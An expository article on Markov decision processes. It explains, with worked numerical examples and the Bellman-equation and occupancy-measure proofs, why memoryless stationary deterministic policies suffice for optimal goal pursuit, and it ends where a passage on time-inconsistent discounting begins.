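# Why memoryless policies suffice for goal pursuit in Markov environments

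## States, policies and what "memoryless" means

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes a system's state and picks an action. The agent then receives a reward, and the system moves, partly by chance, to a new state. Operations researchers have used the model since the 1950s to plan stock orders, machine repairs and queues. It is also the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

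The central theorem about MDPs is that an agent needs no record of what it has already done, even when its goal is distant. A rule that depends only on the current state can do as well as any rule that uses the whole past. How significant this result is depends on what counts as a state, which rules are being compared and what the agent is trying to maximise.

### States and the Markov property

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds the model from a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and probabilities for where the process starts. Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function, r(s, a), assigns a number to each choice of action in a state, though in some versions, including Grand-Clément's, the reward can also depend on the next state. A discount factor γ, at least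 0 and less than 1, reduces a reward's weight for each step of delay. The environment is everything outside the agent, as Sutton and Barto define it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook.

The "Markov" in the name refers to a condition on the transitions:

P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The left side is a forecast of the next state based on everything that has happened so far, and the right side is a forecast based only on the present state and the action just taken. The Markov property holds when the two forecasts always agree. Earlier events may have strongly influenced how the system reached its present state, but knowing them does not improve the forecast once the present state and action are known.

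Whether the Markov condition holds depends partly on how the modeller describes the situation. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) defines the state as "all relevant information available to the decision maker". It counts information as relevant if, together with the chosen action, it determines the rewards and transition probabilities. In Tetris, one of the book's examples, the state is the arrangement of blocks on the screen plus the shape waiting to fall.

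A state in chess must include more than the positions of the pieces. Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces and still have different futures. It may be White's turn in one and Black's in the other, or White may have lost the right to castle in one because the king moved and came back. The state must therefore also include the side to move, the castling rights and any pawn open to capture en passant. The drawing rules also require a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and a list of earlier positions that could still recur. Given all this information, and an opponent whose play depends on nothing else, the order of the earlier moves is of no further use.

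A castling right in chess is a fact about the past, but it belongs in the state because it still affects what can happen. The Markov property allows the state to include such facts, and requires it to include every one that matters to what happens next.

### Goals, rewards and value

The modeller writes a goal into the rewards of an MDP, which has no separate component for goals. The simplest way is to give a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. Schmidt-Thieme's lecture slides, *Planning and Optimal Control*, do this for a small labyrinth on a five-by-five grid, with walls on eight of the tiles. The agent starts in one corner, and the exit is in the opposite one. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. The reward is 1 at the exit and 0 on the other sixteen open tiles.

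If the run ends at the exit, the agent collects the 1 only once. The labyrinth is then a small case of what Kallenberg, in *Finite State and Action MDPs*, calls a target problem, where the aim is to reach a particular state at the lowest cost or with the highest probability. Kallenberg's other examples include a gambler who wants to reach a certain fortune.

To compare ways of behaving, one adds up the rewards that each can expect. The value of a state s under a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) is

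V(s, π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … | s₀ = s ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. In the labyrinth the shortest way out takes eight moves. With γ = 0.95, a policy that follows it gives the starting tile a value of 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. A policy that wastes two moves on the way gets 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60. Discounting therefore turns "get out" into "get out soon", although nobody has written speed into the reward.

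Puterman and Chan offer two readings of the discount factor. Under the first, a factor of 0.95 means that the decision maker is indifferent between one unit of reward next period and 0.95 units now. Under the second, the decision maker does not discount, but the process has a 5 per cent chance of stopping permanently after each period, regardless of the actions taken. The two readings are equivalent for every policy. In the labyrinth, the second reading makes 0.66 the chance that the run lasts long enough for the agent to reach the exit.

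### Policies, from the widest class to the narrowest

A history is the full record of states and actions up to now, including the present state. A history-dependent policy, the most general kind, can use any part of this record. In the labyrinth, such a policy could make the agent turn round whenever it reaches a tile for the second time.

A Markov policy can use only the current state and the time. It could send the agent right from the starting tile at the first step and up from the same tile at any later step, but its choice could not depend on where the agent had been in between. A stationary policy can use only the current state, so if it sends the agent right from the starting tile once, it does so every time.

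Each of these kinds can be deterministic or randomised. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each situation it distinguishes, while a randomised policy assigns probabilities over actions, from which the agent draws. Grand-Clément remarks that randomising can be awkward in practice: a hospital would have trouble explaining why two patients in the same condition got different treatments because of a random number generator.

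Every stationary policy is a Markov policy that ignores the time, and every Markov policy is a history-dependent policy. The best history-dependent policy is therefore at least as good as the best stationary policy, but it is not obvious whether it can be better.

Even if a history-dependent policy performed better, it would require far more storage. A deterministic stationary policy for the labyrinth lists one action for each of the seventeen open tiles. A history-dependent policy must specify an action for every possible history, and after eight moves from the start there may be 4⁸ = 65,536 of them. Puterman and Chan note that this storage requirement grows exponentially with the length of the problem, which generally rules out such policies for long problems.

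The word "Markov" describes how the environment responds to the agent. The next state can still depend on earlier states if the agent's choices do. Under the rule about turning round on a second visit, the next tile depends on which tiles the agent has already visited, so the sequence of tiles is not a Markov chain even though the labyrinth has the Markov property. Puterman and Chan make the same observation about MDPs in general.

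Feinberg and Shwartz warn in the *Introduction* to their *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* that "there is no standard terminology for policies", and the meaning of "memoryless" varies between authors. In *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, Derman and Strauch (1966) let a memoryless rule depend on the time as well as the state. A narrower sense is more useful here, in which a memoryless policy takes only the current input and applies the same rule at every step. The exception is a problem with a deadline, where the best action can depend on the time remaining.

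### Memoryless, short-sighted and aimless

Being memoryless restricts only what a policy takes as its input. It does not imply that the agent is short-sighted or lacks a goal. How short-sighted the agent is depends on the discount factor γ, and in the extreme case, γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Whether the agent has a goal depends on the rewards.

Suppose the labyrinth has a second door beside the starting tile, and stepping through it gives an immediate reward of 0.1 and ends the run. An agent with γ = 0 takes the door, since no other first move gives any reward. An agent with γ = 0.95 values the far exit at 0.66 and walks past the door. The choice switches at a discount factor of about 0.75, where γ⁸ equals 0.1. A memoryless policy is enough for either agent, and they differ only in how much weight they put on later rewards. Even with a complete record of the run, the agent with γ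 = 0 would still take the door, because the record does not change what it is maximising.

Kallenberg describes the decision maker's task as balancing immediate and future reward, since a high reward now may lead to a state that offers less reward later. A memoryless policy can strike this balance because choosing the policy takes future rewards into account. The agent can then follow it by looking only at the current state.

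Only a change in the rewards can remove the goal. If the reward is 0 at the exits as well as everywhere else, every policy in the labyrinth has a value of 0, whether or not it uses the past and whatever the discount factor, so no route is better than another. When the reward at the far exit is restored to 1, a memoryless agent has as definite a goal as any other agent in the labyrinth.

### The theorem and where it came from

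In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, some stationary deterministic policy has at least as high a value from every starting state as any other policy, including those that use the whole history. This is part of what Grand-Clément calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs", which has a short proof.

The theorem compares only the best policies of each kind, so a particular memoryless policy can still perform badly. For example, a stationary policy that sends the agent up from one tile and down from the tile above it will keep the agent moving between the two forever, whereas an agent that remembered its earlier moves might notice the loop.

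Several people contributed to the result. According to Kallenberg, Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games already contained one of its main computational methods as a special case, though the connection was noticed only later. The name "Markov decision process" comes from Bellman, whose 1957 book, according to Puterman and Chan, also introduced many of the basic concepts. Howard's 1960 book, which grew out of a doctoral thesis at MIT, added policy improvement, which starts from a stationary policy and repeatedly replaces it with a better one. In 1962, Blackwell gave the rigorous treatment, proving that stationary policies are optimal in the discounted case by showing that Howard's procedure converges. Blackwell writes in the paper's abstract, available at Celebratio Mathematica, that Howard had already solved the discounted problem.

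Derman's 1962 paper *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* showed that, for several control problems, the optimal rules lie in a subclass of all possible rules, and that linear programming can find them there. In 1964 Blackwell addressed memory directly by considering someone who observes two things before acting, only one of which affects the payoff. He showed that letting the choice depend on the other is "pointless" when the pair comes from a known probability distribution, though it can sometimes help if the problem is posed differently. Derman and Strauch showed in 1966 that any rule, however much of the past it uses, has a counterpart that uses only the time and the current state and yields the same probability of each state and action at each step.

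All of these results assume that the agent can see the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state at each step. Loch's *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* and other papers call a policy in this setting memoryless if it acts on the current observation alone. Such a policy can do worse than one that uses memory.

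## Why knowing the past adds nothing: the proof

Two standard proofs show that some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every policy that uses the history. One sets an upper bound on the value of any policy, then finds a memoryless policy that reaches it. The other starts from a policy with memory and builds a memoryless one that takes each action in each state as often as the original does.

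### Two routes to a goal

A small MDP illustrates both arguments. An agent starts in state A and has to reach a goal state, G. It has two actions in A. "Direct" moves it to G with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in A, while "detour" always moves it to state B. The only action in B is "go", which moves the agent to G with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in B. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering G and no other rewards. Once in G, it stays there.

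The discount factor is 0.9. The agent receives the reward on the move that enters G, so success is worth 1 on the first move, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third.

The value of B follows from a short equation. The agent gets an expected reward of 0.9 at once, and with probability 0.1 it is back in B one step later:

V(B) = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × V(B), so V(B) = 0.9 / 0.91 = 0.9890

Taking the detour from A delays this by one step, so the detour is worth 0.9 × 0.9890 = 0.8901. Always going direct is slightly better, because its value v satisfies v = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × v, which gives v = 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.9091.

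An agent with a memory could also try the direct route once and switch to the detour if the attempt fails. This policy is worth 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8901 = 0.9005, which is better than the detour but worse than always going direct. Switching is a mistake because the agent is back in A with the same odds as before, so if going direct was the better choice the first time, it still is.

The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* sketches a proof of this intuition. Suppose a policy continues differently after two histories that end in the same state. We can change it so that, after the history with the worse prospects, it continues as it would after the other. This cannot lower the policy's value, because the same behaviour from the same state has the same consequences.

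In the example, "direct once, then detour" has a value of 0.9005 at the start but only 0.8901 after a failure, although the agent is in A both times. If the agent instead restarts the whole policy after the first failure, the value rises to 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.9005 = 0.9052. Repeating the change gives 0.9074, and further repetitions approach 0.9091. Because there are infinitely many possible histories, a proof along these lines would have to handle an endless series of changes, which working with values avoids.

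### The Bellman equation

Suppose that there is a list of numbers W(s), one for each state, with

W(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The bracket contains the expected reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted average of W over the states to which the action may lead. The equation requires W(s) to equal the largest of these brackets. In the example, W(G) is 0 and the other two equations are

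W(B) = 0.9 + 0.09 W(B)

W(A) = max { 0.5 + 0.45 W(A), 0.9 W(B) }

The solution is W(B) = 0.9890 and W(A) = 0.9091, with "direct" giving the maximum in A.

So far, W is only the solution to some equations. We have not yet shown that such equations always have exactly one solution, or that this solution is the best value any policy can achieve, including policies that use the past.

### Why the equation has exactly one solution

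Let T be the operation that takes any list of guesses w and returns a new list, by putting w into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

(Tw)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) ]

A solution of the Bellman equation is a fixed point of T, a list that T leaves unchanged. T is a γ-contraction, meaning that if two lists differ by at most d in every state, applying T to both gives lists that differ by at most γd.

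If the two lists are u and w, then for any state and action the reward is the same in both brackets, so the brackets can differ only in the terms γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) and γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′). Because the probabilities add up to 1, the difference between these terms is γ times an average of the gaps between u(s′) and w(s′). Each gap is at most d, so the terms differ by at most γd. The action that is best under u therefore scores at most γd less under w, so the maximum under w is at most γd lower. The same holds with u and w exchanged, so the two maxima differ by at most γd.

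T therefore has at most one fixed point. If two fixed points were a distance d apart, applying T would leave that distance unchanged. But T also brings them within γd of each other, so d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0, and the two points are the same.

T also has a fixed point. If we apply T repeatedly, starting from any list, each change is at most γ times the size of the one before. The sum of the remaining changes therefore shrinks to zero, so the lists converge to a limit, and T leaves that limit unchanged. This is a case of Banach's fixed point theorem.

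In the example, the figures converge even from a wild guess. If the starting guess is 10 for both A and B, the successive figures for A are 10, 9, 4.55 and 2.55, falling towards 0.9091. The first application reduces the largest error from 9.09 to 8.09, slightly more than the guaranteed reduction of 10 per cent. If the starting guess is 0, the figures for A are 0, 0.5, 0.81, 0.883, 0.897 and 0.904.

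After k applications, the figures that start from 0 give the best value the agent can get in k steps. The best move in A is the detour with two or three steps left and the direct route with four or more, so a problem with a deadline may need a policy that depends on the time.

Contraction alone proves that the solution is unique only among bounded lists, but every list is bounded when the number of states is finite. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* give an example with infinitely many states. The state is a non-negative number s that moves to s/γ at every step, with zero cost. The true value is 0 everywhere, but αs satisfies the Bellman equation for any α, since γ × α × s/γ = αs. The false solutions, those with α ≠ 0, are all unbounded.

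Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, checked this part of the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which a small trusted core verifies every logical step. Their proofs include the contraction property, the unique fixed point and the existence of a stationary deterministic optimum when states and actions are finite. They also filled a gap in Puterman's standard textbook, which defines T as a maximum over whole decision rules without proving that one rule attains the maximum in every state. Such a rule exists because changing the action in one state does not affect the bracket for any other state, so the best actions can be chosen separately and combined.

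### Why no use of the past can beat the solution

Now take any policy π at all, including one that randomises or depends on the whole history in some elaborate way. Consider the moment just before its action at step t, when the history is hₜ and the current state is sₜ. If the policy picks action a, the expected reward plus the discounted W of the next state is

r(sₜ, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | sₜ, a) W(s′)

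The Markov property enters the proof here. The agent's forecast of the next state may use all of hₜ, but by the Markov property that forecast is just P(s′ | sₜ, a). The expression is therefore one of the brackets in the Bellman equation for sₜ, and W(sₜ) is the largest of those brackets. If the policy randomises, the result is an average of brackets, which cannot exceed the largest either. In every case,

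E[ rₜ + γW(sₜ₊₁) | hₜ ] ≤ W(sₜ)

The history may decide which action the policy picks, but it cannot lift any action's bracket above W(sₜ).

The rest is addition. Averaging over all histories, multiplying by γᵗ and rearranging gives

E[ γᵗrₜ ] ≤ E[ γᵗW(sₜ) ] − E[ γᵗ⁺¹W(sₜ₊₁) ]

When one adds these inequalities for steps 0 to n − 1, each subtracted term cancels against the next one added, leaving

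E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ ] ≤ W(s₀) − γⁿE[ W(sₙ) ]

As n grows, the last term shrinks to 0 because W is bounded and γ is below 1. The left side approaches the value of π, so V(s₀, π) ≤ W(s₀) for every policy π, including policies that use memory.

A memoryless policy reaches this ceiling. The greedy policy for W takes an action in each state that gives the maximum in the Bellman equation. Each inequality above then becomes an equality, so the value of the policy is W(s) from every starting state s. The greedy policy uses only the current state, does not randomise and applies the same rule at every step, which proves the theorem. *Markov Decision Problems*, which gives the proof in this form, credits the result to a 1965 paper by Blackwell.

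The inequality also shows exactly how much value a policy loses by departing from the greedy one. "Direct once, then detour" is greedy on its first move. If that move fails, the agent takes the detour from A, where the bracket is 0.8901 instead of 0.9091, a shortfall of 0.0190. This happens with probability 0.5 and is discounted by one step, so it lowers the value at the start by 0.45 × 0.0190 = 0.0085. Subtracting this from 0.9091 gives 0.9005, the value found earlier (figures are rounded).

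A small change to the example shows what goes wrong without the Markov property. Suppose a failed attempt jams the door between A and G, so no later direct attempt can succeed. The chance of reaching G directly from A is now 0.5 before a failed attempt and 0 after one, so the Bellman equation has no single probability to use. Trying once and then taking the detour is still worth 0.9005, but is now the best policy. The best policy that uses only the agent's location goes direct with a probability of about 0.11 each time and is worth about 0.8907. The theorem still holds if the modeller includes the condition of the door in the state, since the agent can then see whether a direct attempt can succeed.

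The proof uses the finite number of actions only to guarantee that some action attains the maximum. Szepesvári, in the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, gives an example with infinitely many actions, a = 1, 2, 3, ..., and rewards 1 − 1/a. Every action is worse than the next one, so there is no best policy of any kind.

Memory does not fix this. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that if a discounted problem of the type they study has an optimal policy, it also has one that is stationary and deterministic. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, had earlier shown that if an optimal policy exists, so does a stationary optimal one, for a class of undiscounted problems in which every policy's total reward is finite.

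### Matching a policy at every step

The proof by values shows that a policy with memory cannot outperform the best memoryless policy, but it shows little about how their behavior compares. Derman and Strauch proved that, for a given starting state, any policy π has a Markov counterpart with the same state and action probabilities at each step.

The recipe is to replace the agent's memory with an average. Imagine a very large number of runs of π from the starting state. Among the runs that are in state s at time t, some fraction take action a. The new policy m takes action a in state s at time t with exactly that probability:

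mₜ(a | s) = P( aₜ = a | sₜ = s, s₀ ), calculated under π

Different runs may reach s at time t by different paths, and π may respond differently to each path. The new policy does not depend on the path, and takes each action there in the same proportion as π does across all these runs.

Derman and Strauch prove by induction that the two policies match. Both start in the same state. Suppose that they have the same probability of each state and action at time t. The probability of being in state s′ at time t + 1 is then, for either policy,

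P(sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) P(s′ | s, a)

This is the step that needs the Markov property. The runs of π that take action a in state s may have different histories, but they all have the same chance of moving to s′, so we only need to know how many there are. Mansour (1999) explains in the lecture notes *Markovian Policy* that equal distributions over states, followed by the same random choice of actions, lead to equal distributions over the next states. The policies therefore have the same state probabilities at time t + 1, and by construction they have the same action probabilities in each state, which completes the induction.

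"Direct once, then detour" does not need this treatment, since an agent in A at any time after the start must have already failed, so it can use the time alone to decide when to switch. An agent does need memory beyond the current state and time if it tosses a coin before the first move and bases its later choices on the result. Suppose it always goes direct on heads, and on tails goes direct once and then takes the detour. The value of this policy is the average of 0.9091 and 0.9005, or 0.9048.

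The matching Markov policy goes direct at the first step, because the agent does so regardless of the coin. Of the runs still in A at the second step, half had heads and half had tails, so the policy goes direct at that step with probability 0.5. All runs in A after that had heads, so from then on the policy always goes direct. Without remembering the coin, it has value 0.5 + 0.45 × (0.9091 + 0.8901) / 2 = 0.9048.

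Strauch and Veinott (1966) proved in *A property of sequential control processes* that for any random choice among rules at the start, there is a single rule that gives the process the same probabilities, so the initial choice adds nothing.

### From a time-dependent policy to a stationary one

Derman and Strauch's policy still needs a clock. Discounting makes it possible to remove the clock, by giving up the match at each separate step and keeping only a discounted total. The discounted frequency of a state and action is

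x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

with the sum running over all steps from 0 onwards. It is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. These frequencies determine the value of a policy, which is the sum of r(s, a) x(s, a) over all states and actions.

For "direct once, then detour", the agent goes direct only at step 0, so x(A, direct) = 1. It takes the detour at step 1 with probability 0.5, so x(A, detour) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The frequency of "go" in B is 0.4451. The expected reward is 0.5 for going direct and 0.9 for "go", so the total is again 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4451 = 0.9005.

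To get a stationary policy, let the agent choose each action in proportion to its frequency in that state:

σ(a | s) = x(s, a) / x(s), where x(s) = Σₐ x(s, a)

In a state that the original policy never visits, the new policy can take any action. In the example, x(A) = 1.45, so each time the new policy is in A, it goes direct with probability 1/1.45, or about 0.69, and takes the detour with probability about 0.31.

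It is not obvious that this policy has the same frequencies as the original, since changing what the agent does in A also changes how often it is there. The proof rests on a set of balance equations. An agent is in state s′ either because the run starts there or because it arrived from some state and action one step earlier, and an arrival counts γ times as much as the step before it. Therefore

x(s′) = start(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

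where start(s′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. These equations hold for every policy, with or without memory. They follow from the formula for P(sₜ₊₁ = s′) in Derman and Strauch's induction, multiplied by γᵗ⁺¹ and added up over time, so the Markov property enters at the same point. In A the equation reads 1.45 = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1, because the only way to arrive in A is by a failed direct attempt.

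Since x(s, a) = x(s) σ(a | s), we can write the balance equations entirely in terms of the state frequencies x(s) and the stationary policy σ. The state frequencies that σ produces satisfy the same equations. If those equations have only one solution, the two sets of frequencies are equal.

The equations have only one solution. Suppose there were two, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences between them. The starting terms cancel, so each difference is γ times a sum of the differences weighted by transition probabilities. This weighting cannot increase their total size, so D is at most γD. Since γ is less than 1, D must be 0, and the two solutions are the same.

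The stationary policy therefore has the same state frequencies, action frequencies and value. A direct calculation for the example confirms this. With p = 1/1.45, the value v satisfies v = p(0.5 + 0.45v) + (1 − p) × 0.8901, so v = 0.9005.

| Policy, starting in A | Frequency of direct | Frequency of detour | Frequency of go | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 1.8182 | 0 | 0 | 0.9091 |
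| Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.9890 | 0.8901 |
| Direct once, then detour | 1 | 0.45 | 0.4451 | 0.9005 |
| Direct with probability 0.69 each time | 1 | 0.45 | 0.4451 | 0.9005 |

According to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), this result comes from a 1988 paper by Borkar, whose proof was for countably many states but also works for much more general state spaces. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) uses the same ratio of frequencies in some problems without discounting, where the expected length of a run has a fixed limit.

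Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) point out in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that reinforcement learning policies often depend on more than the current state, for instance because a program combines several policies or updates its policy while it runs.

The construction does not use the rewards, so the stationary policy matches the original under every reward function at once. This is useful when there are several objectives. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites a related result that history-dependent Pareto-optimal policies achieve the same combinations of values as Markov ones. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

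Policies with equal frequencies can still behave differently in a single run. "Direct once, then detour" always begins with a direct attempt and never makes a second. The stationary policy begins with the detour in 31 per cent of runs and makes at least two direct attempts in 24 per cent. These differences cancel out in the discounted totals, but an observer who saw many complete runs could easily tell the two policies apart.

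The matching stationary policy also depends on where the run starts, as Szepesvári stresses. Suppose the agent always moves from a further state, C, to A, and its policy is to go direct in A at step 0 but take the detour at any later step. If the run starts in A, this is "direct once, then detour", and a matching stationary policy must give A a value of 0.9005. If the run starts in C, the agent reaches A at step 1 and takes the detour, so a matching policy must give A a value of 0.8901. No single stationary policy can therefore match it from both starting states.

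The frequency argument shows, for each starting state separately, that stationary policies can do as well as any others, but it does not by itself give one policy that is best from every state. In *The Fundamental Theorem*, Szepesvári first uses the Bellman equation to find a policy that is the best memoryless one from every state, then uses frequencies to show that policies with memory cannot beat it from any state.

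### Why the best policy need not randomise

The stationary policy built from frequencies usually randomises, whereas the theorem promises one that does not. The gap closes once the search for a policy becomes a linear programme, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a):

maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) ≥ 0 and the balance equation for each state.

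Every policy, with or without memory, yields frequencies that satisfy these constraints. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy them are the frequencies of a stationary policy that chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / x(s). The maximum of the linear programme is therefore the best value any policy can achieve. In a chapter on this method, Lasserre traces it to work by De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne in the early 1960s.

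The programme for the example is small enough to solve by hand. Let d be the frequency of going direct and e the frequency of the detour. The balance equation for A is d + e = 1 + 0.45d, or 0.55d + e = 1. Each unit of direct is worth 0.5 and each unit of detour 0.8901, which includes what follows in B. Substituting for e gives

value = 0.5d + 0.8901e = 0.8901 + 0.0104d

The possible pairs (d, e) form a line segment. The agent always takes the detour at one end, where d = 0, and always goes direct at the other, where d = 1.8182. The value rises steadily from the first end to the second, so it is highest when the agent always goes direct. The policy "direct once, then detour" has d = 1 and lies 55 per cent of the way along.

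A different policy has the same frequencies. The agent tosses a biased coin once at the start. With probability 0.55 it goes direct every time, and with probability 0.45 it takes the detour every time. Its frequencies are 0.55 × 1.8182 = 1 for direct and 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 for the detour. Its value is the weighted average of 0.9091 and 0.8901, which is again 0.9005. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so one of the two deterministic policies must do at least as well.

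The same reasoning works in general. The frequencies that satisfy the constraints form a bounded shape with flat sides and corners, and every point in it is a weighted average of the corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. With n states there are n balance equations, so by a standard result about linear programmes, at most n unknowns are nonzero at a corner. Suppose start(s) is positive for every state. Each state then has a positive frequency, so at least one of its actions does too. Since at most n unknowns are nonzero across the n states, the agent takes exactly one action in each state.

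A weighted sum always reaches its maximum over such a shape at a corner, though other points may tie with it, so some deterministic policy is always among the best. Every starting state has positive weight, so a policy that fell short of the optimal value from even one of them would have a lower total. A policy with the highest total is therefore optimal from every starting state.

The value is not a linear function of the probability that the agent goes direct. Going direct with probability 0.69 each time puts the value 55 per cent of the way along the segment, because failed attempts return the agent to A, where it chooses again. Szepesvári uses a two-state example to show that a problem that is linear in the frequencies can be non-linear in the probabilities that define the policy.

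Every linear programme has a companion, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual seeks the smallest numbers W(s) for which

W(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′)

for every state and action. The smallest such numbers are the solution of the Bellman equation. The proof by values used just this inequality to put a ceiling on every policy, while the proof by frequencies describes everything that lies beneath the ceiling.

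### Optimal policies that do use memory

The theorem shows that a policy can be optimal without memory, but it does not show that every optimal policy is memoryless. An exercise in *Infinite horizon MDPs* considers two different deterministic policies that are both greedy for the optimal value. A policy that uses one at odd steps and the other at even steps is also optimal, though it is not stationary.

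Such ties are easy to create. If "direct" succeeded with probability 81/181, or about 0.45, instead of 0.5, the value of always going direct would equal that of the detour. Every policy in the example would then be optimal, including one that switches routes after the third failure or follows any other rule based on the past.

Even without a tie, a policy with memory can be nearly optimal and can beat many memoryless ones. At the original odds, "direct once, then detour" loses less than 1 per cent of the best possible value, and it does better than always taking the detour, which requires no memory. An agent that changes its route after a failure may therefore still be performing well, so good performance does not prove that an agent has no memory.

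## How a goal is pursued without being remembered

An agent with no memory can still finish a task of many steps. It needs a goal and a measure of its progress. The designer sets the goal before the run begins, either in the policy or in the reward from which the agent works out a policy. The agent gets the measure of its progress from the current state.

### A wall in five courses

Suppose an agent has to build a wall five rows of bricks high. The state is the number of rows standing, from 0 to 5. At each step the agent can lay a row, which always succeeds, or rest, which leaves the wall as it is. It gets a reward of 1 for laying the fifth row and no other rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9.

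Now suppose that someone switches the agent off after every step and wipes everything it has worked out. When it starts again, it has the same reward function, the same model of what its actions do and the same discount factor. It reads the height of the wall, solves the problem from there and takes the first action of the solution. In effect, a new planner takes over before every course, and makes this comparison:

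| Courses standing | Value of laying now | Value of resting once, then laying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0.5905 |
| 1 | 0.7290 | 0.6561 |
| 2 | 0.8100 | 0.7290 |
| 3 | 0.9000 | 0.8100 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | 0.9000 |

The planner at each step lays one course of bricks, and the wall is complete after five steps. A planner that finds three courses in place can lay the fourth without a record of who laid the first three or when.

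If someone knocks the third course down overnight, the next planner finds two courses and lays the third again. The damage lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.81, but the right action is still to lay. An agent that works through a stored list of five "lay" commands would build the same wall if nothing went wrong, but if a course fell after the third command, it would carry out the last two and stop with four courses standing.

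Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, contrasts a stored sequence of decisions with a rule that determines the present decision from the current state. Bellman argues that the rule is enough because anyone who always knows what to do now never needs to know later decisions in advance. Either method can work when outcomes are predictable, but Bellman considers it virtually impossible to find the best plan by listing all the sequences when chance affects the outcome.

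### Where the goal is stored

The restarted planner stores a reward function and recomputes its policy each time. A simpler agent could store only the policy, which Puterman and Chan also call a contingency plan. For a small problem, the policy can be a lookup table. The table for the wall has six rows, with "lay" for heights 0 to 4 and "rest" for height 5.

This table contains no reward, and the goal shows only in the height at which the entries change, which would be 3 for a three-course wall. Different rewards can produce the same table, so the policy alone does not always determine the reward. For example, a reward of 1 for each of the first five courses would also produce this table.

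Both agents therefore need some storage, but only for things that stay the same throughout the run, because the only record that has to change is in the wall.

The two designs respond differently if the goal changes. Suppose the agent can also remove courses, and after the third course the owner decides to clear the site and changes the reward to match. The next planner starts taking the wall down, but an agent with a stored table lays the last two courses unless someone recomputes the table.

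A change in the model can also interrupt the work. If the new model wrongly predicts that a fourth course will always bring down the whole wall, the next planner finds no way to reach five courses. It then assigns every action a value of 0, so continuing to build ranks no higher than stopping.

### Why successive planners agree

When the reward, model and discount factor stay the same, Bellman's principle of optimality explains why each planner continues the previous planner's plan. Bellman writes that whatever the first decisions were, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the resulting state.

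To see why, split the value of a plan π at step k:

V(s₀, π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ ] + γᵏE[ value of the rest of π from step k ]

Suppose a plan π is optimal, but after some k-step history with probability p > 0, a different continuation would be better by g. Switching to that continuation after this history would leave the earlier rewards unchanged and raise the value of the whole plan by γᵏpg, where γ is the discount factor. This contradicts the optimality of π, so no better continuation exists. By the Markov property, the value of the best continuation depends only on the current state, so a planner given only that state can find a continuation that is just as good.

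Unlike the old planner, the new one ignores rewards already received, which no action can alter, and starts counting delay from zero. Neither difference affects the choice. When the old planner looks ahead to the moment when three courses stand, it values finishing without a rest at 0.6561 and resting once at 0.5905. The new planner, which starts at that moment, values them at 0.9 and 0.81. These are the old values divided by 0.9³, so their order is the same.

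The argument covers only situations that the original plan could lead to. In the model of the wall, courses never fall, so a plan could be optimal from the start and still contain a bad instruction for a damaged wall. The restarted planner avoids this problem by solving the task again from the wall's current height, and the lookup table avoids it because its policy is optimal from every height.

Successive planners may choose differently when two actions tie. With discounting, this does no harm because a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to the optimal value function (*Dynamic Programming*, 2024).

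### Discounting that makes planners disagree

Planners can disagree even if the rewards and the model never change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers a person who plans future consumption and can reconsider later. Strotz concludes that the person will generally abandon the plan that is best today, even if everything turns out as expected.

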